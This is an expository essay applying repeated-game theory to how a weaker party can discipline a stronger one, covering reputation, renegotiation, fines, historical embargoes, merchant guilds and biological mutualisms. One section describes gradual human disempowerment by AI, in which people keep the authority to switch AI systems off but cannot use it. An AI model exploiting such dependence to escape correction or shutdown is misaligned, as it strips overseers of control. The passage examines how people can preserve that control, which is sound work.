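A little doubt about the strong party changes this. In a 100-round trust game, each trader deals once and knows the whole history. The strong party's δ is above two-thirds, and there is a 1% chance that it is committed to honouring every deal. An ordinary strong party will cheat in round 100 if anyone trusts it, so the last trader will trust it only if they believe it is at least 50% likely to be committed. In round 99, an ordinary strong party may deal honestly so that it will be trusted in round 100. That possibility makes round 99 safer for the trader, so a belief of 25% is enough. The belief required halves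 with each step back from the end.

With seven rounds left, the confidence a trader needs in the strong party before trading is below 1%. There is then an equilibrium in which the strong party honours every deal up to round 93 and then starts to cheat with some probability. Traders learn almost nothing from its honesty in round 93 about what it will do in round 100. Once a trader stays out near the end, trade stops for good, because the next trader has learned nothing new and would need to be more confident than the last.

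Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare introduce reputation through a similar game, in which a chain store faces a fixed number of possible competitors one after another. In the models that economists published in 1982, the store fights early competitors so that later ones will think it enjoys fighting. The weak party in a trust game should expect the strong party to build a reputation in the same way. A strong party that knows when the relationship will end may be honest for most of it, and the risk of cheating is concentrated in the last few rounds.

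### When good conduct looks bad

Wanting a good reputation can also make a strong party behave worse. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) construct a case in which this effect destroys all the value of the trade. In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) detail the example and extend it.

A mechanic serves a stream of motorists. Each car is equally likely to need a new engine or a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair is worth 1 to the motorist and the wrong one −2, and the mechanic has the same payoffs. If the motorists were sure of this, the mechanic could do the right repair every time and everyone would benefit. But they think there is a 1% chance that the mechanic replaces every engine, whatever the car needs, and they see only which repairs earlier motorists got.

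An honest mechanic replaces the engine half the time and a bad one always does, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. With these numbers, eight replacements in a row would drive customers away for good. If there have been seven and the next car needs an engine, a patient honest mechanic is tempted to do a useless tune-up instead, because it would prove the mechanic isn't bad. Customers foresee this, so they stay away after seven replacements. The mechanic then has the same temptation after six, to avoid reaching seven. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the first customer, so a very patient mechanic ends up with almost nothing.

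Ely and colleagues trace this result to two features. Customers can stay away, which hides what the mechanic would have done, and every action that makes customers willing to come might look like the work of a bad mechanic. The problem persists if customers later learn whether the repair worked, unless that information is perfectly accurate. It also persists if some mechanics are committed to honesty, as long as customers think such mechanics are rare enough. Ely and colleagues suggest the argument may apply to doctors, stockbrokers and governments deciding whether to ask the International Monetary Fund for help.

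The problem does not arise in the basic trust game because nobody could mistake honouring a deal for cheating. In many real agreements the two are harder to tell apart, and a weak party that leaves at the first suspicious act may push a well-meaning strong party into doing what looks good rather than what is right. Ely and Välimäki also show that when all the parties are long-run players, they can avoid the loss.

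### Reputations that fade

Fudenberg and Levine's bound concerns the strong party's average payoff as seen from the start, in which early rounds count most. Cripps and colleagues study what happens much later. They find that when customers see only imperfect signs of its conduct, the strong party can't keep a reputation forever for behaviour it would rather depart from in a single round. Customers almost certainly learn what kind of player it is.

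In the simplest equilibria, customers' behaviour depends only on how likely they think it is that the strong party is committed. An ordinary strong party must then cheat at least some of the time. If it always behaved like a committed one, both kinds would produce bad results equally often, so customers would learn nothing from a bad result and the strong party would lose nothing by cheating a little. No single act reveals which kind it is, but over many rounds it produces bad results more often than a committed party would. The general proof, which also covers other equilibria, is similar. Customers' beliefs eventually settle at some level, and after that one more bad result hardly changes them, so the strong party loses almost nothing by cheating a little.

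This does not happen if customers see every action perfectly, because a single betrayal would then expose the strong party at once, which gives it good reason never to commit one. A long good record therefore deters cheating better when breaches are easy to see, and can make the next small breach safer for the strong party when they are not.

Trade can continue after the strong party's reputation has gone. Cripps and colleagues show that play settles into an equilibrium of the game in which the strong party's motives are known. With enough patience, that equilibrium can still include some cooperation under the threat of withdrawal. Reputations can also last if something keeps renewing the doubt about those motives. *Replacement and Reputation* (2025) lists models in which they survive because the strong party's character changes over time, because several long-run players compete, or because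 customers have short memories. In the models with changing character, customers can never be quite sure that the government or firm they trusted last year is still the same kind of player, so it has to keep proving itself.

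## Testing whether the weaker side would really stop trading

The patience condition assumes that the weak party would carry out its grim trigger threat, even though doing so would mean giving up an honest trade in every later round. If δ is 0.95, honest trade forever is worth 20 to the weak party and 40 to the strong party. It is worth the same after a betrayal, while refusing to trade gives both of them 0. So if the strong party apologises and proposes to carry on as before, the weak party gains 20 by agreeing.

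Trade breaks down if the strong party expects to be forgiven, even though forgiving looks sensible after any single betrayal. Such a party will cheat, collect its 6 and apologise again. A weak party that forgives every time gets −1 a round and would do better never to trade.

### Threats that both sides would rather drop

Subgame perfection does not address this problem because it requires only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. But after a betrayal, the two parties can talk and change their strategies together. Farrell and Maskin (1989) argue in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* that players who believe cooperation can last would not give it up just because one of them once cheated.

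Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, shows the difficulty in a two-round game. In the first round, two players can get 4 each, but either could get 5 by cheating. The second round has a good equilibrium, in which each player gets 3, and a bad one, in which each gets 1. If the players don't discount the second round much, they can cooperate in the first by agreeing to play the bad equilibrium after any cheating. But if they can talk again before the second round, they will choose the good equilibrium whatever has happened, so nothing deters cheating in the first round.

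Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it is subgame-perfect and none of the futures it prescribes is better for both players than another. They note that Bernheim and Ray independently arrived at the same definition in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games* (1989).

Complete honesty fails this test in the trust game. It gives the weak party a payoff of 1 per round, the most it can get. Any punishment that leaves the strong party with less than 2 also leaves the weak party with less than 1, so both would rather abandon the punishment.

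A less honest bargain can pass. Suppose the strong party honours three deals in four, which gives the weak party an average of 0.5 and the strong party 3. After an unauthorised betrayal, the weak party trades in only half the rounds, chosen at random, and the strong party must honour every deal. The weak party still averages 0.5, so it is in no hurry to forgive, while the strong party drops to 1. By Farrell and Maskin's condition, this is the limit. Under a more honest bargain, the weak party would have to trade in more than half the rounds to avoid losing by the punishment, and the strong party could then earn more by cheating during the punishment than it did under the bargain. (Strictly, patient players can get as close to three in four as they like.)

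One weakness of the test is that never trading passes it, because that equilibrium has only one possible future, so the parties have no better one to switch to. The test also assumes that an old agreement loses all force once both sides would rather drop it. Farrell and Maskin describe work by de Marzo in which either player can always insist on returning to the original plan, and many more threats then survive. A weak party might therefore gain by making forgiveness difficult, for instance by writing its refusal to trade into law.

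*Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Safronov, 2025) models the renegotiation itself. For one class of two-player games, it finds an essentially unique outcome in which each player's payoff is proportional to what that player could gain by deviating from cooperation. If that rule carried over to the trust game, the weak party would do badly, because it cannot profit from breaking the bargain.

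### Making the cheat pay

A punishment is better if it benefits the victim of the defection. Van Damme's *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1986) shows that the folk theorem holds in the prisoner's dilemma even if every punishment has to benefit the punisher. The published version (1989) disproved Farrell's conjecture that only mutual defection would survive renegotiation.

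In Farrell and Maskin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 0. A player who defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with −1. A player who cheats must then cooperate for one round while the victim defects. The victim is willing to carry out this punishment because it gets 3 that round instead of 2. The cheat accepts −1 because refusing would only postpone the return to cooperation. This works whenever the discount factor δ is at least one-third. Grim trigger has the same threshold in this game, so a punishment the players would actually carry out requires no more patience.

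The trust game has no such move, because the strong party can't give the weak party more than 1 within it. It needs a separate payment. Goldlücke and Kranz (2013), in *Renegotiation-Proof Relational Contracts*, study repeated games in which the players can transfer money in every round. Suppose the weak party adopts the following rules:

1. After a betrayal, it trades again only once the strong party has paid a fine, F.
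2. Payment settles the matter, and honest trade resumes in the same round.
3. If the weak party trades without being paid, it forfeits the fine and honest trade resumes anyway.

With δ at 0.95, a fine F paid one round after the strong party cheats must satisfy 0.95F ≥ 4 to cancel the gain of 4 from cheating, so F must be at least about 4.2. The strong party will pay at most 40, the value of the trade it would regain.

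The last condition is that the weak party must be willing to hold out if the strong party refuses to pay. Let e be what a round without trade costs the weak party, on top of the gain of 1 that it misses. If it gives in, its future is worth 20. If it holds out for one round and then receives the fine, its future is worth −e + 0.95(F + 20). Holding out is at least as good only if

F ≥ (e + 1) / 0.95

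| Cost to the weak party of a round without trade (e) | Smallest fine worth holding out for | Smallest fine that also deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| 20 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| 37 | 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 53.7 | more than the strong party would pay |

The threat fails once e exceeds 37. Grim trigger stops being subgame-perfect much sooner, once e exceeds 1, because the weak party would then rather be cheated than go without trade. The prospect of a fine gives the weak party a reason to endure a round without trade.

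But 37 is the limit only if the strong party gives in after one round. If the weak party expects to wait three rounds, it can bear a loss of at most about 11 a round, and if it expects to wait ten, only about 2. The strong party may well wait if the fine is close to 40, since it would then gain almost nothing from resuming trade. It may also hope that the weak party will give in first. Anyone judging a bargain therefore needs to know how long the weak party could hold out as well as how much it would lose each round.

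### Who needs the trade more

Political scientists and sociologists reached a similar view of power without using algebra. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that a country gains power over its trading partners from being able to interrupt trade with them, particularly if they would struggle to replace it. The sociologist Richard Emerson made the more general claim in 1962 that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, in *Power and Interdependence* (1977), distinguished the immediate harm from a cut-off from the harm that remains after a country has had time to adapt. In the fine example, a weak party could survive a high e for one round if it could adapt by the next.

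In 1807, Britain was at war with France, and its navy was seizing American ships and forcing sailors into service. The United States could submit, go to war or stop trading. President Thomas Jefferson chose to stop trading, and in December Congress closed the country's ports to almost all foreign commerce. *The Welfare Cost of Autarky* (Irwin, 2005) reports that exports of American goods fell from $49 million to $9 million in a year. The prices of the main exports fell by about 27%, while import prices rose by about a third. Irwin estimates the total cost at about 5% of the national product.

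The Americans ended the embargo after 14 months, with British policy unchanged. The House of Representatives had approved it by 82 votes to 45, but in February 1809 voted 82 to 33 against keeping it. In New England, where merchants suffered badly, support among Jefferson's own party fell from 19 votes to 1. Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury Secretary, had warned in 1794 that an embargo might drive the government to "a disgraceful retreat". Putting the refusal to trade into law did not make it last, because the people it hurt could vote to repeal it.

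Unequal dependence explains part of this failure. O'Rourke (2006), in *War and Welfare*, estimates that trade disruption cost the United States about 5 to 6% of its welfare a year, and Britain less than 2%. However, these are averages for 1807 to 1814, which include a British blockade of the American coast. O'Rourke also cites Frankel's earlier finding that the relative price of imports rose more in Britain than in America during 1808. So the embargo itself may have hurt Britain at least as badly as the United States, but Britain still did not concede.

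According to Irwin, the embargo stopped most of the trade despite smuggling, and its main problem was that it didn't weaken Britain's resolve to cut off neutral shipping in its struggle with France. In trust-game terms, Britain valued the gain from cheating more than the trade. A weak party can therefore be wrong about its leverage even if it correctly estimates how much losing the trade would hurt the other side.

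A narrower American ban on British imports in 1811 apparently did better. Irwin notes that it coincided with a downturn in Britain and seems to have contributed to Britain's decision to relax its rules on American shipping. O'Rourke also cites research by Hufbauer and colleagues that found roughly a third of twentieth-century sanctions succeeded. So cutting off trade sometimes works, but a party with no other weapon shouldn't count on it.

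### When people depend on AI

People who rely on AI for food, medicine or administration could face a much higher e than the Americans did. The embargo made sugar and cloth expensive, but if AI systems ran the supply chains, hospitals and payment systems, stopping them could kill people within days.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could slide into such a position without any AI seizing power. Economies, states and cultures now serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, strikes and boycotts lose force, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. The paper compares such a state to those that live on oil revenue.

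The same process makes leaving harder. Firms that keep humans in charge may lose to those that don't. Workers and employers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over. People may also need AI to take part in ordinary life, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the courts. If so, humans would lose leverage, because refusing to trade would hurt the stronger party less, if at all, and hurt humans more.

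The argument rests on incentives and historical comparison rather than measurement. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted. But a weak party can become dependent on a system long before it can do everything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to switch an AI system off, yet be unable to use them because it has no workable alternative. *The Closing Window* (2026) expects the most visible disadvantages of restraining AI to grow as economies and armies come to rely on it.

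Loss of skill is the easiest part of this to measure. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that organisations often use AI to make quick savings at the expense of human abilities they still need. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, cite two studies of this loss. In one, 19 experienced endoscopists worked with AI for 12 weeks, and their rate of detecting precancerous growths fell by 21% when they went back to working without it. In the other, students who had used GPT-4 freely scored 17% lower than others on exams without it.

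Park and colleagues build these findings into a model in which people learn by practising, forget what they don't practise, and hand over more work as AI outperforms them. In the model, once AI gets good enough, skill collapses instead of declining smoothly. But for each of these fields, they chose the rate of forgetting to match a single observed decline, so the match doesn't test the model.

They also describe a total loss of skill as almost irreversible, which overstates what their equation implies. If people stopped using AI altogether, reaching half of full skill would take only about four times as long from no skill as from a quarter of full skill. The greater difficulty is that people would have to do without both the AI and the skill in the meantime.

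### Keeping exit affordable

Stockpiles are the simplest way to lower e. If a store of food and medicines covered every cost of a stoppage except the lost gains from trade, the weak party in the fine example could hold out for as many as 21 rounds in return for a fine near 40. It would have to pay for storage and replace whatever spoiled. But it can't stockpile services such as a diagnosis or a day's work by a tax office. A strong party that can see the store also knows roughly when the supplies will run out.

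Retained skills protect services that nobody can store. In Park and colleagues' model, doing one task in five without AI nearly doubles the skill that people keep. People do those tasks more slowly or less well, however. A hospital whose doctors read every fifth scan unaided would miss some tumours that AI would have caught, although it could reduce the harm by letting AI check their readings afterwards. A firm that does this voluntarily has higher costs than its rivals, so skills may survive only where regulators require everyone to practise.

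*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds independent fallback systems and tested procedures for switching to them. The fallback equipment costs money but sits idle most of the time, and each realistic test interrupts normal service. The interruptions may themselves be useful, since occasional AI failures increase human skill 2.7-fold in Park and colleagues' model.

The weak party could also withdraw only partly, keeping the services it can't do without. *The Closing Window* suggests that a government restraining AI development should ideally let people go on using existing systems, which would make restraint less of a sacrifice. But in the trust game, if the weak party keeps trading at more than a third of the old level whatever happens, the strong party can cheat on all of that trade and still earn more than the 2 a round it would get from complete honesty. The weak party must therefore be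 able to give up more than two-thirds of the exposed trade, or make sure that whatever it keeps is hard to cheat on, such as AI systems that run on its own machines and that it can inspect and repair without the strong party's help.

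## Organising a boycott by many weak traders

So far the weak party has mostly been a single player who can end all the trade by refusing. Many separate traders are in a worse position, because each controls only a small share of the trade and the strong party may be willing to lose any one of them. Medieval merchants faced this problem with foreign rulers. In *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) modelled it as a repeated game and concluded that merchant guilds, organisations of traders from one town or region, arose because they made rulers' promises of protection believable. Greif covers the model and its evidence in more detail in a book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* (2006).

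### A ruler and a hundred traders

A medieval ruler might invite foreign merchants to his city, tax them and promise to protect them. Once they arrived, he could rob them or save money by leaving them unprotected. Stone castles gave defenders the advantage, and attacking a distant port was expensive and risky, so the merchants could seldom do more than stay away.

Suppose that 100 traders come every round, the ruler's δ is 0.95, and he gains 6 by robbing a trader. The traders are interchangeable, but the value to him of each additional one falls steadily, from 1.9 a round for the first to 0.1 for the hundredth, so the average is 1. Losing 1 in every later round is equivalent to losing 19 today.

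| What happens | Ruler gains | Ruler loses |
|---|---|---|
| He robs one trader, who never returns | 6 | 1.9 |
| He robs twelve traders, who never return | 72 | 45.6 |
| He robs one trader, and all 100 stay away | 6 | 1,900 |
| He robs all 100 traders, and all stay away | 600 | 1,900 |

If each victim retaliates alone, the ruler does best by robbing twelve traders. He stops there because each of the remaining 88 is then worth at least 0.32 a round to him, just enough to make robbing another unprofitable. If all the traders would leave after any robbery, he robs nobody.

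In the general model, x traders produce trade worth f(x), which peaks at some number x\*. The ruler collects a share τ of that value in tax and spends a share c on protection, so an honest ruler earns (τ − c)f(x) a round. If he leaves a small fraction of the traders unprotected and only they stop coming, his net gain per unit of that fraction is

cf(x\*) − [δ/(1 − δ)] × (τ − c) × x\*f′(x\*)

The first term is the protection cost the ruler saves by cheating, and the second is the future income he loses. At the peak, one more trader adds nothing, so f′(x\*) is zero and the second term disappears. He therefore cheats however patient he is. The folk theorem doesn't help, because it assumes the cheated player can take away something of value.

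Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, object that this result depends on how the model measures the cost of protection. It assumes that a ruler who neglects a trader saves the average cost of protection. If he saves only the marginal cost of protecting that trader, his gain shrinks along with the trader's value, and retaliation by victims alone works as well as a guild would. Von der Fehr and Harbord accept that the original result holds for a ruler who confiscates goods, since a marginal trader's cargo can be worth as much as anyone's. Anyone judging a bargain should therefore compare what the strong party could take from its least valuable partner with what that partner's future trade is worth.

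### Spreading the news

Greif and his co-authors allow for cheated traders warning others. They assume that, for each trader the ruler cheats, up to a fixed number of others hear about it and leave too. This still doesn't deter the ruler when trade is at the level that maximises its total value. If he cheats a small fraction of the traders, his gain is proportional to that fraction, but his loss is roughly proportional to its square, because the first traders to leave are worth almost nothing. His gain therefore exceeds his loss whenever the fraction is small enough.

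The argument holds only if the market is so large that each trader hardly counts. In the example with 100 traders, the ruler can't rob fewer than one, and even the hundredth trader is worth something to him. If two friends left with each victim, he would lose 6.7 by robbing one trader and gain only 6.

A guild can do better by telling every trader. In the third version of the model, it learns of the cheating and announces an embargo, but has no power to enforce it. If everyone obeys, the ruler's decision depends on what the average trader is worth to him rather than the last one. He stays honest if

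c ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (τ − c)

which simplifies to δ ≥ c/τ. A ruler who taxes trade at 10% and spends 4% on protection needs a δ of only 0.4. At a tax of 5% he needs 0.8, since he then has less to lose from an embargo.

### Why traders break an embargo

In this version, traders obey the embargo because they expect the ruler to rob anyone who comes to trade. He would rob them, because he expects the embargo to hold next round however well he behaves. Greif calls these expectations implausible, since a ruler desperate for trade would welcome traders. The previous section's problem, that both sides would rather drop a threat than carry it out, is worse here because the ruler can make a separate deal with each trader.

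An embargo makes the ruler's promise to treat embargo breakers well easier to believe. As traders leave, each one who remains becomes more valuable to the ruler, until he has a selfish reason to treat them well. With 100 traders, once twelve have gone, the other 88 can safely ignore the embargo, because each can protect itself by threatening to leave. The guild can then threaten the ruler with a loss of only 2.4 a round, down from 100. Embargo breakers may also get unusually good terms, because they have fewer competitors and the ruler needs less tax from them to make his honesty worthwhile.

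In the fourth version, the guild can punish members who break ranks. Many guilds controlled trade in their home towns, so they could take away the steady profits that members earned from retail monopolies and toll exemptions. Under Flemish rules of 1240, anyone who defied a ban could not sell, lodge or eat with the other merchants, and members who dealt with the outcast were fined.

The embargo can work without every trader joining. With the numbers above, five traders who always left when the ruler robbed somebody else would protect all 100. If robbing a trader gained him 12 rather than 6, it would take thirteen. These traders would have to stay away even though the ruler would treat them honestly, so they need some reason beyond their own safety.

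Von der Fehr and Harbord argue that a guild can give traders a reason to keep to the embargo without punishing anybody. In their version, the guild ends the embargo as soon as the ruler pays compensation. If he has robbed one of the 100 traders, a payment of 6.4 cancels his gain. He would lose 2.4 in every later round if he traded with the 88 embargo breakers instead, so he would rather pay. If he is about to get all his traders back, he has no reason to treat an embargo breaker well in the meantime, especially as the guild won't defend one. The traders foresee this and stay away.

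Real merchants did ask for compensation. Von der Fehr and Harbord report that in 1407 the English government negotiated payments for Hanseatic losses to English pirates to avoid an embargo. But guilds and towns made an effort to punish embargo breakers, which suggests that they didn't trust self-interest to keep everyone in the embargo.

Even this guild has to limit the number of its members, because otherwise traders would keep entering past the peak. A guild with that power would probably set the limit well below the peak, since each trader makes more profit when there are fewer of them.

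### The embargoes of Bruges

The strongest historical evidence concerns German merchants in Bruges, the main trading city of Flanders. Any visiting German merchant could join their local organisation, called a Kontor. In 1280, after repeated abuses, they and most of the other foreign merchants moved their trade to nearby Aardenburg. Bruges came to terms after two years, and the Germans returned.

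Bruges then respected the rights of the other foreigners but ignored its agreement with the Germans. Greif attributes this to the weakness of the Kontor, which had authority over Germans in Bruges but not over those at home who might want to trade there during an embargo. The Italian and Spanish merchants were better organised, so Bruges had more to fear from them.

The German towns learned to discipline one another in a different dispute. In 1284 Norwegians plundered a German ship, and the towns stopped exporting grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway. They posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. When merchants from Bremen refused to cooperate, the other towns shut them out of every Kontor. Famine forced the Norwegians to make amends. (Few weak parties can threaten a famine, and stopping ships at sea goes beyond withholding one's own trade.)

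From 1307 to 1309 the Germans, this time acting alone, embargoed Bruges again. Bruges gave way and kept to the new agreements, and trade in Flanders grew for about fifty years.

The next big dispute began around 1350, when Bruges refused to compensate the Germans for losses they had suffered in Flanders during the war between England and France. The Hansa, the league of German towns, responded by tightening its organisation. At its first general assembly, in 1356, it put the Kontor in Bruges under its own authority. It declared an embargo in 1358 and threatened to permanently expel any town or merchant that disobeyed. Bruges tried to split the league by offering privileges to Cologne, which refused. Kampen, a town outside the league, accepted a similar offer. Bruges settled in 1360.

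The contrast between 1280 and 1307 fits the theory well. The city and the merchants were the same, but by 1307 the Germans had become better at acting together, and they got a lasting agreement without help from the other foreigners. But this is evidence from one city, and other things also changed between those years.

A successful embargo also doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards. In 1340 the ruler of the Persian city of Tabriz confiscated the goods of many Genoese traders, and Genoa banned trade with the city. Genoa enforced the ban. When a sick merchant travelled home through Tabriz in 1343, his father had to defend him before Genoa's board of overseas trade, which acquitted him because he had carried no merchandise. In 1344 the ruler promised to repay the losses, and the Genoese returned in large numbers. But he did not protect them as he had promised, so robbers were able to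 kill many of them and take goods worth 200,000 lire. When a later ruler invited the Italians to return, they refused to rely on a promise.

### Did guilds really protect traders?

Dessí and Ogilvie (2004), in *The Political Economy of Merchant Guilds*, reject this account of why guilds existed and argue that guilds colluded with rulers. A ruler couldn't easily see how much trade there was, so tax collectors could keep part of what they raised. Merchants knew local conditions and had capital, so a ruler could sell them a monopoly for a fixed sum and collect more than his officials would have brought him. Consumers paid for this through higher prices.

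Their main evidence is that most guilds were local. The first guilds date from the tenth and eleventh centuries, while merchants began setting up colonies abroad only in the early twelfth. A local guild could hardly have restrained its own ruler by a boycott, because its members lived where he could punish them. Guilds abroad often relied on force from home. When the ruler of Ceuta confiscated Genoese goods in 1231, Genoa sent a fleet. Ogilvie later developed the case against guilds in a book.

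A longer version of the paper, *Social Capital and Collusion*, challenges the idea that guild boycotts worked. Most big ports had several rival guilds from different cities. When Pisa's merchants boycotted Sicily in 1137, the Genoese and Venetians went on trading there. Merchants from smaller nations kept goods flowing through Alexandria and Beirut during Venetian boycotts. Smugglers weakened the Bruges embargo of 1358, and when it ended, Flanders rewarded the chief embargo breakers, Kampen and Nuremberg, with trading privileges. Dessí and Ogilvie concede, though, that the embargo hurt Flanders.

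*The Rise, and Fall of the Merchant Guilds* (Gelderblom and Grafe, 2010) argues that guilds protected long-distance traders from crime, war and confiscation and, according to von der Fehr and Harbord, describes the collusion view as "anachronistic".

The two sides disagree less about boycotts than about guilds in general. Even if guilds began as local monopolies, their control over members may have let them organise embargoes when they traded abroad. Some trade got around the Bruges embargo of 1358, as Dessí and Ogilvie say, but Bruges settled anyway, as one would expect if a boycott can work without being complete. Their examples from Sicily and the Levant are more worrying for a weak party, because disciplining its own members does not stop outsiders from taking over the trade.

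Their argument also suggests a danger in organising a boycott. An organisation that can keep its members from trading can sell the use of that power, and the strong party may be the best customer. Even Greif grants that the Hansa, once secure, used its power to crush competing traders. So a weak trader outside the organisation may be no safer than before, and may now have the organisation as an opponent too.

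Strong parties may still want the weak to organise, as medieval rulers did when they let foreign merchants elect consuls and hold their own courts. In the model, the ruler gains because more traders come if they believe his promises. In Dessí and Ogilvie's account, he gains because the merchants pay him. One can distinguish these explanations by checking whether trade grows after the traders organise and whether newcomers can join.

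### Punishment among strangers

Members of a large group can sometimes keep each other honest without any organisation. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that this is possible even when people keep changing partners and know only what has happened to them. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, explains the method. Strangers meet at random in pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each person cooperates until a partner cheats them, then cheats everyone they meet. Their victims do the same, so cheating spreads and eventually reaches the person who started it. If people are patient enough, this prospect deters them from cheating first.

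Defection spreads exponentially at first, so traders in a much larger population need to be only a little more patient. But someone who has just been cheated may prefer to keep cooperating for a while to slow the collapse. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved this by making the punishment milder. One way to do this is to restart cooperation from time to time, using a random signal that everybody can see. Ellison's version can also survive small, occasional mistakes.

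For these results to hold, players need only see what their current partner does, without knowing anyone's name or history, but almost everyone must follow the rule. Wolitzky reports later work with Takuo Sugaya in which each player has a small chance of being someone who always cheats. In a large anonymous population, cooperation then almost disappears, because one more cheat makes no noticeable difference. Recognising partners doesn't help if the same two people seldom meet again. Cooperation can return if people tell each partner what they know about everyone else.

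Contagion suits traders of similar power, who can all cheat and be cheated. A merchant robbed by a ruler can't punish him by cheating other merchants. That would hurt people equally exposed to the ruler and ruin any trade the merchants have with each other. If they deal only with the ruler, they have no such trade through which contagion could spread.

Players also have less incentive to punish by withdrawing than by cheating. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who has been cheated loses nothing immediately by cheating the next partner. But a buyer cheated by one seller still gains by buying from the next, who is probably honest. Wolitzky notes that this makes contagion much harder to sustain between buyers and sellers. A trader who hears that the ruler has robbed somebody else is in a similar position, because his own trade may still be profitable and safe.

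Gossip is more useful against a much stronger party. Suppose the ruler robs one of the 100 traders, and everyone who knows about it stops trading with the ruler and tells one more person each round. All 100 have stopped by the eighth round after the robbery, and the delay reduces the ruler's loss only from 1,900 to about 1,370. So in a small community, news can travel fast enough without a guild, but getting people to act on it is harder.

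### Agreeing on what counts as a betrayal

Traders who all know the facts can still fail to act together if they disagree about whether the strong party did anything wrong. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, studies this problem among citizens who want to limit a government. He treats defending rights as a coordination problem that differences between citizens make harder. Limits last only if respecting them is in officials' own interest.

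Suppose a ruler takes 6 from one group, gives 2 of it to another and keeps the rest. Resistance works only if both groups join. The second group gains 2 today by not resisting, so it will help only if it expects to be a victim later and thinks the first group would then help it in return. The ruler can exploit any doubt about either expectation.

Weingast applies the framework to the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when English political leaders replaced their king. Deposing a ruler is a stronger punishment than withholding trade, but traders planning a boycott have the same difficulty as citizens in agreeing when to act.

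Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that collective punishment needs a reason for each person to take part and a shared standard of what deserves punishment. Merchants seem to have understood this. In 1261 wool buyers from several towns in and around Flanders agreed to boycott any English seller who gave false weight or sold a false product and refused to make amends. Each town appointed one man to judge complaints. When Bruges settled with the Hansa in 1360, the two sides wrote out the merchants' privileges in enough detail "to prevent any one-sided interpretations".

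### Judging whether a boycott would hold

An organiser first needs to know who would learn of a betrayal. Traders who sign confidential contracts, or who can't tell a betrayal from bad luck, may never discover that others have had the same experience. Someone they all trust can help by collecting complaints and announcing a verdict, as the wool buyers' judges did.

Members of the group may gain by breaking a boycott, but so may outside rivals who take over the trade, as the Genoese and Venetians did in Sicily. The threat of expulsion deters members only if membership is worth more to them than the special terms the strong party can offer. If it isn't, the group may hold together better by demanding modest compensation, because that gives the strong party a cheap way to end the dispute.

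Finally, the need for a guild depends on whether the strong party can deal with each trader separately. A ruler who can pick his victims will start with those he would miss least. If he had to treat all 100 traders alike, he could rob either everyone or no one. Robbing everyone would gain him 600 and cost him 1,900, and the traders would need no guild to organise the boycott, because each would have his own reason to leave.

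## Checking who can find another partner: evidence from biology

A boycott fails if outsiders take over the trade. Similarly, when a single trader walks away, the strong party feels the loss only until it finds a replacement. Biologists have studied this problem in mutualisms, relationships between species that benefit both sides. Johnstone and Bshary, in *Mutualism, market effects and partner control* (2008), point out that in many of these relationships one side has far more scope to exploit the other. Often the victim can do little except end the encounter. Animals and plants have no courts or contracts, so their behaviour is a fairly clean test of what leaving can achieve by itself.

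### Choice, control and fidelity

In 1991 the biologists James Bull and William Rice distinguished two ways in which cooperation between species could last. In partner fidelity, two individuals stay together long enough that whatever helps one eventually benefits the other. In partner choice, individuals pick cooperative partners and avoid or abandon bad ones. Biologists also use the term partner control for changing a partner's behaviour by punishing it or cutting its rewards. The terms overlap. *Helping in humans and other animals*, for example, counts partner choice as a form of control, because a cheat does worse when its partner leaves.

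Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein added supply and demand in 1994 with their theory of biological markets, in which two classes of traders exchange goods or services, such as food for protection. According to *The cleaning goby mutualism* (Soares et al., 2008), traders prefer the partners that offer most, and the rate of exchange depends on how many traders there are in each class. Among pied kingfishers, for example, unrelated birds help breeding pairs raise their chicks, perhaps so that the pair will not evict them from the territory. A breeder with several helpers can easily do without a lazy one, and Noë and his colleagues found that each helper did more of the work, relative to the parents, when more helpers were present.

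### Clients that can leave and clients that cannot

The bluestreak cleaner wrasse is a reef fish less than ten centimetres long that eats parasites off other fish, called clients. It prefers to eat the mucus that protects their skin, and biologists treat a bite of mucus as cheating. A predatory client could eat the cleaner in return, but most clients eat algae or plankton and can't retaliate this way. The cleaner is therefore the strong party despite its size, because only the cleaner can cheat.

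Some clients, called visitors, range widely enough to reach several cleaners. When a cleaner bites them, they typically swim off and may visit a different one next time. Residents can reach only one cleaner, and they usually respond to a bite by chasing it, which goes slightly further than staying away.

In 2002, Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter tested the value of having an alternative. They offered cleaners two plastic plates with equal amounts of food. They removed the "visitor" plate if the cleaner ignored it, but left the "resident" plate available. Cleaners soon learned to serve the visitor plate first. However, the experiment measured only the order of service and did not measure cheating.

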